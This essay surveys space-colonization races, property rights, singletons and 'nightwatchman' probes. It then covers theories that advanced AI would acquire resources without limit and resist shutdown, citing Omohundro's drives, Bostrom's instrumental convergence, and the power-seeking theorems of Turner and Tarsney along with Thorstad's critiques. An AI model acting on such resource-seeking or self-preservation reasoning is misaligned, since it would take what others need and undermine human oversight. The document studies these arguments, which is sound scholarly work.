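A civilization that wanted to save distant matter for later, or to leave it alone, would have to keep others from taking it. In Hanson's model it could not do this, because nobody owns an empty star system until a seed lands there. Wei Dai, Nick Bostrom and others asked whether colonists could settle ownership before they left, and how much they would lose if they didn't.

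### Overuse and the race to claim

Economists call a resource a commons when many people can use it and nobody can keep the others out. The Space Review's *The Moon and the Tragedy of the Refrigerator* gives the example of students who share a refrigerator. The food often runs out because they would rather eat it than restock it. They overuse it because each student gets the whole benefit of a sandwich but shares the inconvenience of an empty shelf with the others.

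A race to claim something wastes value in a different way. Suppose a plot of land is worth 100 gold coins to whoever reaches it first, and ten equally good riders compete for it. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, so each may be willing to spend up to 10 coins on a faster horse. If they all spend 10, the race uses up 100 coins, the full value of the land. This waste occurs even though the land has a single owner as soon as the winner arrives and nobody has overused it.

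Hanson's colonists lose most of their resources in this second way. In the earlier worked example, a colony at the front launches about 22,000 seeds for each one that founds a new colony. A single owner of the whole region would have no rivals to race and could settle it with far less material. Colonists who left after 15 years instead of 27 would advance at 0.422 times the speed of light instead of 0.440. They would use about 140 seeds for every 100 light-years, so the wave would be only 4% slower but need less than a hundredth of the material.

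Hanson has pointed out that settlers in a rush may even arrive too late, because the first to arrive may build roads or make discoveries that help those who follow, and they aren't paid for this. His model of space has little innovation and no shared infrastructure, so there the race does make people hurry too much.

The usual remedy is ownership. *Space exploration and economic growth* notes that economists have long thought property rights important for using resources efficiently, although many researchers have studied ways to manage space without them. The law journal article *Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective Action Problem* (1997) compared private property with the central regulation envisaged in the 1979 Moon Treaty, both of which need someone to enforce them, and suggested that private property might create more wealth.

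### Rights allotted before departure

Dai suggested property rights to Hanson within a week of the paper's announcement. He thought the problem would be fairly simple if the rights were perfect. People would divide up the stars before anyone left home, and each colonist could then work out the best way to settle their own share. The idea resembles Drexler's proposal to give everyone a permanent, saleable share of space. Dai expected imperfect rights to be harder, because the outcome would depend heavily on which rights people could enforce.

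Hanson thought catching violators would be the hardest part of enforcing property rights. He called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its land rush officially began in 1889. Without property rights, colonists would already move as fast as they could sustain, so if rights changed anything, they would slow down those who obeyed them. A sooner would then pull ahead, and the resources needed to catch one would grow roughly exponentially with its lead.

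In the worked example, enforcers who stop as often as the sooners can't gain on them, so they have to skip stops, and far fewer seeds survive the longer flights. Flying 200 light-years at once instead of in two flights of 100 saves one 27-year stop, which closes a gap of about 12 light-years but takes 22,000 times as many seeds. Skipping two stops closes a gap of 24 light-years and takes about 485 million times as many.

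Dai replied that other colonists in the same area would be the enforcers, and could stigmatize all of a violator's descendants and attack them on sight. Hanson answered that the enforcers would have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestry, and that sooners who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care. Both had a point. Most of a sooner's descendants would eventually fall behind the front, where law-abiding colonists could refuse them a place to land. But the few who stayed in front would escape punishment and claim the new territory.

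Dai also suggested that large stretches of the front might belong to colonists with a common ancestor, who could keep the peace among themselves. Hanson accepted that this would make enforcement easier within a region, but thought the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders. Colonists might concentrate their resources there and leave the interior relatively untouched, which could even explain why astronomers have seen no colonization wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

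Hanson preferred to leave property rights out of his 1998 model because he could not predict behaviour that depended on the colonists' values. The model therefore leaves open whether people who cared about the outcome could prevent the race.

### A single decision-maker

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that the race could be prevented, but only by coordination at the highest level. He described two futures in which evolution keeps producing capable, complex agents but eliminates what makes life worth living. In one, uploads save money by hiring specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their deciding, until no conscious being is left. In the other, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on dull, intense labour, because anyone who stops to dance or tell jokes falls behind. Dai and Hanson both commented on the paper.

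Bostrom didn't predict either outcome. He argued that if competition leads in such a direction, individuals cannot escape it by making better choices for themselves, because those who choose otherwise will outgrow them.

Bostrom considered two remedies. One is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate nearly all copying mistakes, but people would still change as they learned and added new abilities, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. The other remedy is to change the incentives, for example by taxing the hiring of modules and subsidizing minds that remain conscious. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would act between countries instead of within them. He concluded that only a power with no rivals could control evolution for long.

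Bostrom called such a power a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, an extremely powerful machine, or even a moral code whose followers enforce it on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed in space. Bostrom lists preventing a colonization race among a singleton's advantages.

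Ordinary property law would not achieve this, because even if it fully protected every existing owner, ruthless competitors could still take unowned stars. Bostrom would count that as a disaster even if nobody else lost anything, because others could have used those stars for better lives.

The speed of light limits a singleton as much as it limits Dai's enforcers. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests building a basic desire to obey the law into every colonizer, much as Moravec wanted to build police clauses into companies. One of the laws would require colonizers to give their offspring the same desire. A singleton could also postpone colonization until it knew how to do this reliably.

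Colonies would have to be very reliable. If a wave founds 100 billion colonies and each has a one in a trillion chance of turning out disobedient, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Digital copying can probably be that accurate, but a colony might also reinterpret its instructions, and nobody knows how to estimate that risk. Behind the front, neighbours already occupy the nearby systems and can contain a disobedient colony, but one at the front can expand into the empty systems ahead.

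*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, gives a more detailed version of the idea. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to enforce a short code of law. The superintelligence would protect property, prevent astronomical amounts of suffering, and stop anyone from triggering a catastrophe that could spread across the universe. It would also enforce rules against racing and stop any probe from leaving its star system without a copy of the superintelligence on board. Enforcement would be local, so nobody would have to wait millions of years for a distant government to respond.

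The proposal has serious drawbacks, which its supporters admit. It could make a bad law permanent. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one flaw could affect every colony, but if their designs varied, at least one would be more likely to be flawed. The machines would probably have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless someone could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the narrow code. Everyone capable of launching a probe would also have to accept the rule, because a probe without a nightwatchman would be one of Hanson's sooners.

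A more general danger is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to compete with or learn from. A badly governed country may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them, or copy what they do better. Bostrom therefore compared creating a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. He still thought life from Earth was more likely than not to form a singleton eventually.

### The period in which coordination could work

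Hanson took a similar view of the timing in his 2008 essay. He argued that the outcome depends on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial era, when the home system can still overrun colonists who break away. He observed that humans already use markets and governments to coordinate on a far larger scale than any other animal, but that no strong government covers the planet and treaties do not restrict most kinds of competition.

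The home system's advantage would be large at first, since an economy that doubles every fifteen years is a hundred times as large after a century. Once growth slowed, weapons would not replace that advantage, because colonists can dodge long-range attacks by moving unpredictably. Hanson wrote that once enough varied colonists had got away, competition could no longer be prevented.

Hanson thought the economy might start doubling every two weeks sometime this century. If energy use grew at the same rate from today's level, it would reach the Sun's whole output in less than two years. Growth within the solar system would then have to slow, possibly before anyone had agreed on rules for the stars.

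The essay also describes how very intense competition could favour cooperative "threads" of related colonists. A thread is a long volume of space along one group's path to the front. Its members would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, so they would waste less than unrelated rivals. The more successful threads would gradually take over more of the front. Threads resemble Dai's regions of common ancestry, except that their members would cooperate to go faster.

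Hanson also changed his mind about the region behind the front, which in 1998 he had expected to be mostly deserted. Ten years later he thought it likely that a few colonists would sometimes stay behind, and that their descendants would make the region "lively and full". Anyone who has held an oasis for a while can defend it with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. The first to stay would therefore keep what they had, and their values would shape the region for a long time.

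Selection at the front would hardly affect the values of the settlers left behind. It works only weakly against leaving anyone behind, because a colony loses almost no speed by leaving a tiny fraction of its resources to a few settlers. Hanson concluded that the settlers' habits might be fairly arbitrary. So even if the race determines who leads, most of the colonized universe could belong to people whom selection had barely influenced. Colonists who cared about the result could influence it by deciding in advance whom to leave behind.

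### How much speed good values cost

The researcher Carl Shulman used similar reasoning in 2012 to argue that the race need not waste much. He imagined two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and then start making people happy.

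The Eudaimonians would have to carry a record of their purpose, but it would take up very little room. A probe already needs an enormous store of information to navigate, mine and build. Shulman guessed that instructions for what to do afterwards might add one part in a billion to that data, and that the data might be a small part of the probe. If the extra data slowed the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion, they would trail the Locusts by only a hundredth of a light-year after 10 billion light-years.

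In an infinite universe, even that handicap would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after a few billion light-years. As fewer places are left to win, the Eudaimonians have less reason to burn resources for speed, and they would have none at the last star systems they reached.

Hanson agreed, provided that the patient colonists first controlled a large share of the front and competed as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. A more sceptical reader also objected that some colonists' goals might mutate, that defence might use up whatever they had saved, and that the probes might suffer on the way. If defending occupied systems takes a lot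 of resources, the objection about defence is serious, because the Eudaimonians might never be able to stop competing.

Shulman's colonists postpone nearly everything they care about. In a harder test, a variant of the worked example, each colony spends half its resources on other goals before every launch.

| | All resources go to seeds | Half go to other ends |
|---|---|---|
| Best stay at each oasis | 27.2 years | 29.1 years |
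| Length of each flight | 100 light-years | 100 light-years |
| Speed of the wave | 0.440c | 0.436c |
| Time to cross 100,000 light-years | 227,000 years | 229,000 years |
| Distance after a million years | 440,200 light-years | 436,400 light-years |

By staying longer, the spenders launch as many seeds as the pure expanders and lose less than 1% of their speed. If nobody else were expanding in their direction, they would settle nearly as much space as the pure expanders while spending as much on their own purposes as on seeds.

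After a million years, however, the spenders would be about 3,700 light-years behind the pure expanders, the length of 37 flights. Where the two groups were heading the same way, the pure expanders would have taken the good systems long before the spenders arrived. The small loss of speed from spending would therefore matter little to colonists with space to themselves, but it would be ruinous for those who share a path with faster rivals.

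Rivals may also move into the spenders' path from the side. Suppose that the two groups advance next to each other. A pure expander at the border can move diagonally, keeping level with the spenders' front while cutting across it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sideways speed is

√(0.44017² − 0.43643²) ≈ 0.057c.

While the spenders cross the galaxy, their rivals could therefore capture about 13,000 light-years of the front on each side. A group whose front was 5,000 light-years wide would lose all of it, while one with a front of 50,000 light-years would keep almost half. This partly supports Dai's suggestion that the pressure applies at the borders. The pressure starts there, but in this example it moves inward about fifteen times as fast as one would expect from the difference in forward speed.

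Shulman's conclusion still holds after this correction. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would gain only about 14,000 light-years sideways over a journey of 10 billion light-years. Faster neighbours pose little threat to colonists who can wait, but those who insist on using resources as they go need a wide front or an agreement.

### Long launches and few generations

All these calculations assume that colonists stop often. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg published a design that almost eliminates stops by launching probes straight to other galaxies. The launches would use only a small part of one solar system, and the probes would repeat the process on a smaller scale to settle the stars in each galaxy. Selection would have so few generations to act on that whoever designed the first probes would largely determine what arrived.

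The design proved that such expansion was possible but was not meant to achieve maximum speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg therefore asked what would happen if two groups from the same civilization competed for the universe. He assumed that nobody could profitably seize an occupied place, because the defenders could destroy its resources before losing it. If the groups have equal technology and no secrets, the one with more resources wins because it can use them to expand faster.

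The poorer group's best hope is to gather more resources before racing for the target. In one of Sandberg's examples, the target is 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of the solar system's resources and arrives after 240 years at 0.83c. The poorer group can manage only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. But if it first spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars and then makes a fast dash, it can win, in as little as 214 years. Sandberg notes that this works only because the richer group made a major mistake by not claiming the nearby stars too.

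Waiting can have other advantages. Over a billion light-years, near the speed of light, travelling faster by one part in a billion saves about a year, so a group could wait that long for the improvement without arriving later. Well-informed competitors might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving. That would give them a long time to negotiate, but a group that expected to lose an open race would have a motive to launch early and in secret.

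Sandberg's estimates of waste are much lower than Hanson's. If matter can be converted completely into energy, one solar system would provide enough to send about 54,000 tonnes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. (Sandberg's own figure is a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.) Beyond a certain speed, dust and radiation make extra energy nearly useless. He concluded that racing would use very little compared with what the colonists gained, unless they needed enormous numbers of probes to get any through a dangerous region, or competitors who had all reached the speed limit launched extra probes to improve their chances of winning.

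The disagreement with Hanson is mostly about the dangers of the journey, which determine how often colonists have to stop. Sandberg still thought colonists on long flights needed rules, and that the decisive choices would come before launch. Nobody can enforce coordination over great distances, so he warned of major waste if colonists lost contact before establishing good ground rules. He put the possible loss at a factor of 10³⁰, but that figure came from the idea of waiting for a colder universe, so it fails along with that idea.

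### Races inside the solar system

Recent writers have turned to competition within the solar system. If whoever controls the solar system can launch the most probes, the race to the stars may be decided before any probes leave. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in artificial intelligence could come to dominate without attacking anyone, partly by claiming resources in space that nobody owns. A country that captured all the solar energy that doesn't reach Earth would control more than 99.9% of the Sun's output.

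The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take over 90% of the solar system. If every country took space resources in proportion to its output, the race would not change anyone's share, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that briefly had 90% of world output because of better technology would normally lose its lead as others caught up, but it would keep that lead if it claimed 90% of the solar system first.

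The head start a side would need to secure most of the resources depends on how fast its machines double. Suppose that two sides' machines double at the same rate, and that each side keeps whatever it occupies until nothing is left to claim. To finish with 90%, a side that starts with 60% of the capacity must grow sixfold before its rival begins to expand, which takes about 2.6 doublings. That is a lead of two years and seven months if the machines double every year, or about eleven weeks if they double every month.

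Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 design shows how steep such growth could be. Their design would dismantle Mercury for solar collectors and use the collectors' energy to dismantle more of it. Mining takes 31 years, and 99% of the material comes in the last four. A recent essay on space governance uses similar figures to estimate that a competitor who began four years after the leader would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion against an initial $500 million. After five years, the multiple would be about 150. The essay suggests that a company could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining. It gives roughly a 70% chance that control of the long-term future will be settled on Earth, a 30% chance that it will be settled in the solar system, and almost no chance that it will be settled by the race between stars that Hanson modelled.

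Critics have questioned nearly every step of this. One argued that countries with the technology would already be racing to expand their economies, so none would wait four years, just as no country today would stop growing for a century. Another thought that growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone needed to go to space. A third objected that most of the required machines don't exist, and that developing them quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, too large for anyone to keep secret. This last objection is strongest against a small company attempting a surprise soon, and weaker against a government, which might not need secrecy if its rivals could see its work but not match it.

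A lead on Earth may not last long enough either. Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious obstacle, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and companies in the leading country would want to sell their products abroad. One commenter disagreed in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion of the essay. The commenter argued that once machines did all the secret research, no human would know enough to leak it and no human spy could join the team, so even a small nation might outgrow everyone else.

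The leader might also try to stop others from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether orbital debris could make launches practically impossible. A shorter version, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, suggests simple ways to reduce the danger, such as inspecting payloads more thoroughly, but acknowledges that much better methods of blocking launches may exist.

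Several countries that had reached space could still take sunlight from one another. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, so countries could race inward until their machines were too hot to work. Friedman suggests treating the right to sunlight as property, so that moving solar cells in front of someone else's could count as a violation. Present law is less clear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations from appropriating celestial bodies, but the United States allows its companies to own what they mine from them, so in practice the first to arrive may take the most.

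Rules about shading or mining would be much easier to enforce than rules about distant stars. Light from Neptune reaches Earth in about four hours, so a government could learn of a violation anywhere among the planets on the same day. It could then cut off the offender's trade or supplies while the offender still depended on them. Dai's plan to divide the stars before departure needs such enforcement only until the last probe leaves carrying the agreed rules.

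## Unlimited acquisition as a default: from selection to instrumental reasons

Hanson's argument explains why competition would push colonists outward. If every probe carried the same enforceable rules, colonists would not have to compete, but they might still fill the galaxy. Since 2007, many writers on artificial intelligence have argued instead that a single machine with no competitors would take everything it could reach, because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. On this view, an advanced mind acquires without limit by default, and anyone who expects restraint has to explain it.

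| | Expansion as a value | Expansion as a product of selection | Expansion as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Growth is good, or at least someone wants it | Colonists differ, their successors resemble them, nobody can hold back the fastest, and the race lasts for many generations | The agent plans well, more resources would serve its goal, and they cost it less than they are worth |
| Whom it covers | People who hold the value, such as those who accepted the Extropian Principles | Whoever ends up at the front, even if most actors wanted something else | Any capable agent with a suitable goal, including one that has no rivals |
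| What defeats it | A change of mind | Uniform colonists, too few generations, or enforcement that reaches the front | A goal that extra resources hardly serve, a competing value, or a cost that outweighs the gain |

Of the three, only the instrumental argument makes a prediction about the typical mind, so it needs the strongest assumptions about how minds work.

### Omohundro's resource drive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the instrumental argument at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) starts from the fact that anything a machine does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). A program that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove any habit that wastes these resources. One of Omohundro's examples of such waste is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto,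 Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving in a circle. He argued from a theorem in economics that an agent with no such weaknesses must act to maximize its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. More resources allow such an agent to achieve more of almost any goal, so it will try to acquire them unless its goals give it a reason not to.

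Omohundro called the tendency to acquire resources a drive, along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. To show that a harmless goal does not make a machine harmless, he imagined programmers who set out to build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most resources are in space. He expected the pull towards space to be strongest in machines that plan far ahead. The abstract of his accompanying paper lists "rapid physical expansion and imperialism" among the effects of the drive. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

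In the talk, Omohundro used a bird to explain how a self-improving machine differs from an evolved animal. Every day for a month, the bird had attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car. In a world full of shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have more young, and the habit would die out. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals actually make, whereas a machine that studies its own design can find a weakness before it causes harm. Moravec had expected the surviving Exes to be those that happened to choose well. Omohundro's machine reaches the same behaviour by planning, without needing rivals or descendants.

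But consistency alone does not make a machine acquisitive. A machine with perfectly consistent preferences might have the goal of winning one game of chess and then stopping. Omohundro's chess machine seeks a spaceship because its utility is the total number of games it wins, which has no upper limit. He granted that designers could give machines goals that limit their use of resources, but thought the machines would still be under pressure to take more.

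Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added two reasons for a machine to acquire resources early. It can use them for longer, which would be true even if it were alone in the universe, and by reaching them first it can keep others from using them. He therefore expected machines to try to be the first to explore every region of space.

This first-mover advantage brings competition back into the argument. Hanson's colonists are at the front because slower ones fell behind, whereas Omohundro's machine hurries because it anticipates a rival that may not exist. If it thinks that waiting would create a 1% chance of losing a star system, it should be willing to sacrifice up to 1% of the system's value to avoid the delay.

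### Bostrom's argument without competitors

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned Omohundro's idea into a general thesis. He argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a very clever machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He then argued that some intermediate aims would help with nearly all such goals, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't need to feel in order to file their tax returns.

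Bostrom argued that a machine without competitors could still have reason to keep acquiring resources. People often accumulate wealth to gain status, friends or a mate, but he called it "entirely unwarranted" to expect that a machine with nobody to impress would stop once it could run its own mind in comfort. With mature technology, he argued, an agent could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything it valued. It could think faster and for longer, create more lives, or build backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

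Bostrom also argued that these resources would take little effort to acquire. Once an agent can build a self-replicating probe, it can colonize much of the observable universe by launching one successful probe, provided that nobody else lives there. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each new star were worth very little. In his example, an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers for planning better uses of the planet, or to build ever stronger defences around it. He expected the result to be a sphere of infrastructure that grew at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of space put everything else out of reach.

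In this argument, competition no longer causes expansion and may even prevent it. Bostrom's clearest case is a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He wrote that an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He thought nobody yet fully understood the strategic questions facing an agent that is unsure whether it has rivals.

In his notes, Bostrom considered two kinds of agent that might be expected to stop. One is an impatient agent. The speed of light limits its growth to a power of time, while its discounting makes future gains shrink exponentially, so it might seem that expansion would eventually stop being worthwhile. Bostrom replied that discounting reduces future costs just as much. Suppose that a probe costs C and brings in resources worth B after d years, and that the agent discounts the future at a rate r. A probe that it will launch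 t years from now is then worth

e^(−rt) × (B e^(−rd) − C)

to it today. As t increases, the first factor shrinks but never becomes negative. If the probe is worth launching now, an identical one will be worth launching in 100 million years.

This works if d stays the same, as it does for an agent that can use matter wherever it finds it. But an agent that cares only about its home planet has to bring the benefits back. A round trip to a star 1,000 light-years away takes at least 2,000 years, and a discount rate of 1% a year leaves only about two billionths of the value after that time. Such an agent might want the nearest stars and ignore the rest of the galaxy, unless extra probes required almost no resources.

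The other agent wants only 32 paperclips. Bostrom pointed out that even this agent could keep acquiring resources, because it could always use them to check again that it had really made 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking carries some penalty. A very small penalty is enough. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in a thousand and each check makes it ten times smaller. If the penalty for each check is a billionth of the paperclips' value to the agent, it will stop after six. Designers could therefore limit such an agent by making it care very slightly about the resources it uses, provided they could get it to measure them as they intended.

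The agent might also lose control of the probes, which may be a much larger drawback. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom wrote that a singleton might refuse to develop a technology that could help rebels. Self-replicating probes could be such a technology, and Sagan and Newman had much the same worry about them. If a distant colony's goals changed, the agent would have created its first rival. Expansion may therefore not be worthwhile, even though the first launch takes few resources.

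### Four cases

When a single agent has no rivals, selection has no variety to act on, and the agent's own values lead it to expand only if they happen to favour expansion. The instrumental argument is strongest in this case. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains why with a mathematical model that treats an agent's position as a menu of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one menu contains everything on another and more, an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers the smaller one. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is the largest menu. Tarsney shows that power close to this would be nearly as attractive, and that agents might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it.

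A singleton with probes that took few resources to build would be closer to that position than any other agent in these debates. But Tarsney calls the link between resources and power "a bit more tenuous" than his results about survival and information, because the link depends on the assumption that generic resources help with every end. They would not help an agent that wanted to leave the stars as they are.

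Suppose that there are many rivals and nearly all of them have modest goals. A civilization content with one star might still want a buffer of empty systems around it, but only if it fears its neighbours. A few exceptions are enough for selection to favour expansion. If one civilization in a thousand wants more territory and doubles its holdings every thousand years, it will own more than all the others together after 10,000 years, even if it never attacks anyone. This is the best case for selection, and it does not require the typical civilization to have any reason to expand.

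An agent whose goal is easily satisfied is harder to predict. Tarsney illustrates this by comparing two positions. If there are ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a good result, to the second, where its chance is 92%. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%.

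Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Agents that are easy to please mainly want protection from the few outcomes they would hate. They might gather material for defences, as Bostrom suggested, or avoid an expansion that could create enemies. Selection would act on them only if they had competitors or spread out and changed.

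Finally, in a well-policed society, some members may want to expand and have good instrumental reasons to do so, but the law can make acquisition not worthwhile. Omohundro regarded laws and cooperative goals as the remedy for the drives. In 2007 he also suggested that weak machines could protect themselves by what he called energy encryption. A weak machine would scramble the free energy it had collected so that only it could unscramble it, and would destroy the key if a stronger machine took over. The stronger machine would then gain more by trading. If this worked, it would protect the kind of backward Ex that Moravec expected its neighbours to eat.

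Policing that reaches the expansion front also stops selection, but it need not stop growth. A society that acts as one agent is a singleton, so the instrumental argument applies to it as a whole, and it may still settle the galaxy, authorizing each new settlement.

### How much the argument owes to the Extropians

Bostrom knew the selection argument. Hanson thanked him and Sandberg for comments on the 1998 paper, and Bostrom used similar reasoning himself in 2004. The personal connections lasted, and Bostrom thanked Sandberg and Sandberg's co-author Armstrong for comments on the 2012 paper. That year he also cited an essay by Alexander Chislenko, whom Hanson had thanked too, from *Extropy Online*, the successor to the Extropians' printed magazine.

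Bostrom's citations suggest a different origin for the argument itself. He cited Chislenko in a passage on whether programs that swap memories and skills are separate persons, Sandberg on brain emulation, and Yudkowsky on the habit of imagining alien minds as human. He cited neither Hanson's paper nor anything by Moravec. In the section on resources, he cited only his own work on whether the world is a computer simulation. He credited the general idea to Omohundro's "two pioneering papers".

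Omohundro based his case on decision theory, especially the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. He had ties to the earlier circle. Yudkowsky spoke at the same 2007 conference, and Omohundro advised the institute that organized it. But his argument did not depend on Hanson's model. Marvin Minsky, one of the Extropians' keynote speakers, had already made a similar instrumental argument for unlimited acquisition, which involved neither competitors nor a frontier. He suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build more computers.

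The shared imagery is even weaker evidence of influence. Any Extropian would have known the ideas behind Bostrom's probes and expanding sphere, and behind Omohundro's remarks on reversible computing and atomically precise machinery. But the Extropians had borrowed the self-replicating probe from older literature, so two writers who both used it may have read the same earlier work.

Someone could reject Hanson's whole account of selection and still accept Bostrom's argument. Both arguments require probes that can copy themselves using few resources and matter that colonists can turn into something useful. But Bostrom's case of a singleton does not require Hanson's other premises, such as varied colonists and unowned stars.

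The 1990s circle probably influenced the scale of Bostrom's conclusion more than its logic. The usefulness of resources shows only that an agent would like more than it has. To conclude that it would want unlimited resources, Bostrom needed a technology that could acquire each additional star with almost no further effort, and he had spent years among people who discussed that technology as a practical matter. His section also assumes that any matter is potentially raw material for what a mind wants, an idea already present in the word "computronium". This influence on his habits of thought is a plausible guess, but none of these papers documents it.

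### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has become one of the most thorough critics of the instrumental argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its supporters tend to run together:

- Certain things, such as power or resources, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
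- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the first claim does not establish the second, because an agent usually has several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people pursue some money and power, but very few would greatly harm others to get them, and hardly anyone seriously wants to rule the world.

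This is a good objection to the idea that usefulness alone predicts behaviour, but it applies less to cosmic expansion than to seizing power on Earth, which is Thorstad's subject, because an empty star system, unlike a bank, has nobody to rob. Someone with all of Thorstad's scruples could still send probes to a billion lifeless star systems, perhaps to make room for more happy people. To hold back, they would need other scruples, such as a wish to leave wild places alone or to save a share for latecomers. An agent could therefore be entirely safe for humans and still acquire without limit.

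Supporters have tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divided the universe into regions and gave an agent a score for the final state of each. The agent moves resources between regions to get the highest total score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources the agent put into a region, plus extra, as solar panels eventually do. They proved that if the extra resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from a region the agent does not care about. If the region's final state can change the agent's score by at most c points, the agent will still take the resources whenever they would raise its score elsewhere by more than c.

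Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several optimists. By 2015 Tipler was arguing that resources beyond Earth are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. They replied that a machine could take those resources and Earth's as well. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others had argued that machines would behave ethically because they would benefit from cooperation and trade. In the model, an agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

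The model also implies that even slight concern for humans would be enough to protect them. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output. If a machine's score rises in proportion to the energy it uses, it would leave Earth that sunlight as long as it valued doing so more than using the energy itself. A machine with no concern for humans would take the sunlight. Either machine would take the other stars, so the model supports unlimited acquisition more strongly than it supports human extinction.

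In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) found the theorems correct but unsurprising. As an example, he wrote that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Designers choose how much weight a machine gives to each region, and they would naturally give the human region a great deal. They could also cap the machine's utility, make it averse to risk, or have it ignore plans that people would probably judge catastrophic. Thorstad added that the theorems assume agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

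An upper limit on utility would remove much of a machine's reason to acquire distant stars. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−n) when it controls n stars. One star gives it 63% of the maximum, and twenty leave it about two billionths short. The remaining hundred billion stars in the galaxy could add no more than those last two billionths. Like the paperclip agent, it might still take them if doing so had no drawbacks, but a slight risk or a mild distaste for conversion would stop it.

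Alexander Turner and colleagues published another well-known theorem in 2021, based on counting options. Suppose a machine could end up in any of 100 lasting states, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is equally likely to favour each of them. It would then choose to be switched off only 1% of the time. More resources usually open up more states, so Turner and colleagues conjectured that most goals would also lead a machine to gather resources, leaving less for others.

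Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contains a thousand states, the same count predicts that the machine will enter it about 91% of the time. If the prediction is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong, because a sensible machine would see the thousand states as much the same, then we cannot learn what machines will want by counting states. Likewise, the matter in a galaxy can take vastly more arrangements than the matter in a planet, but this attracts only an agent that cares about the differences.

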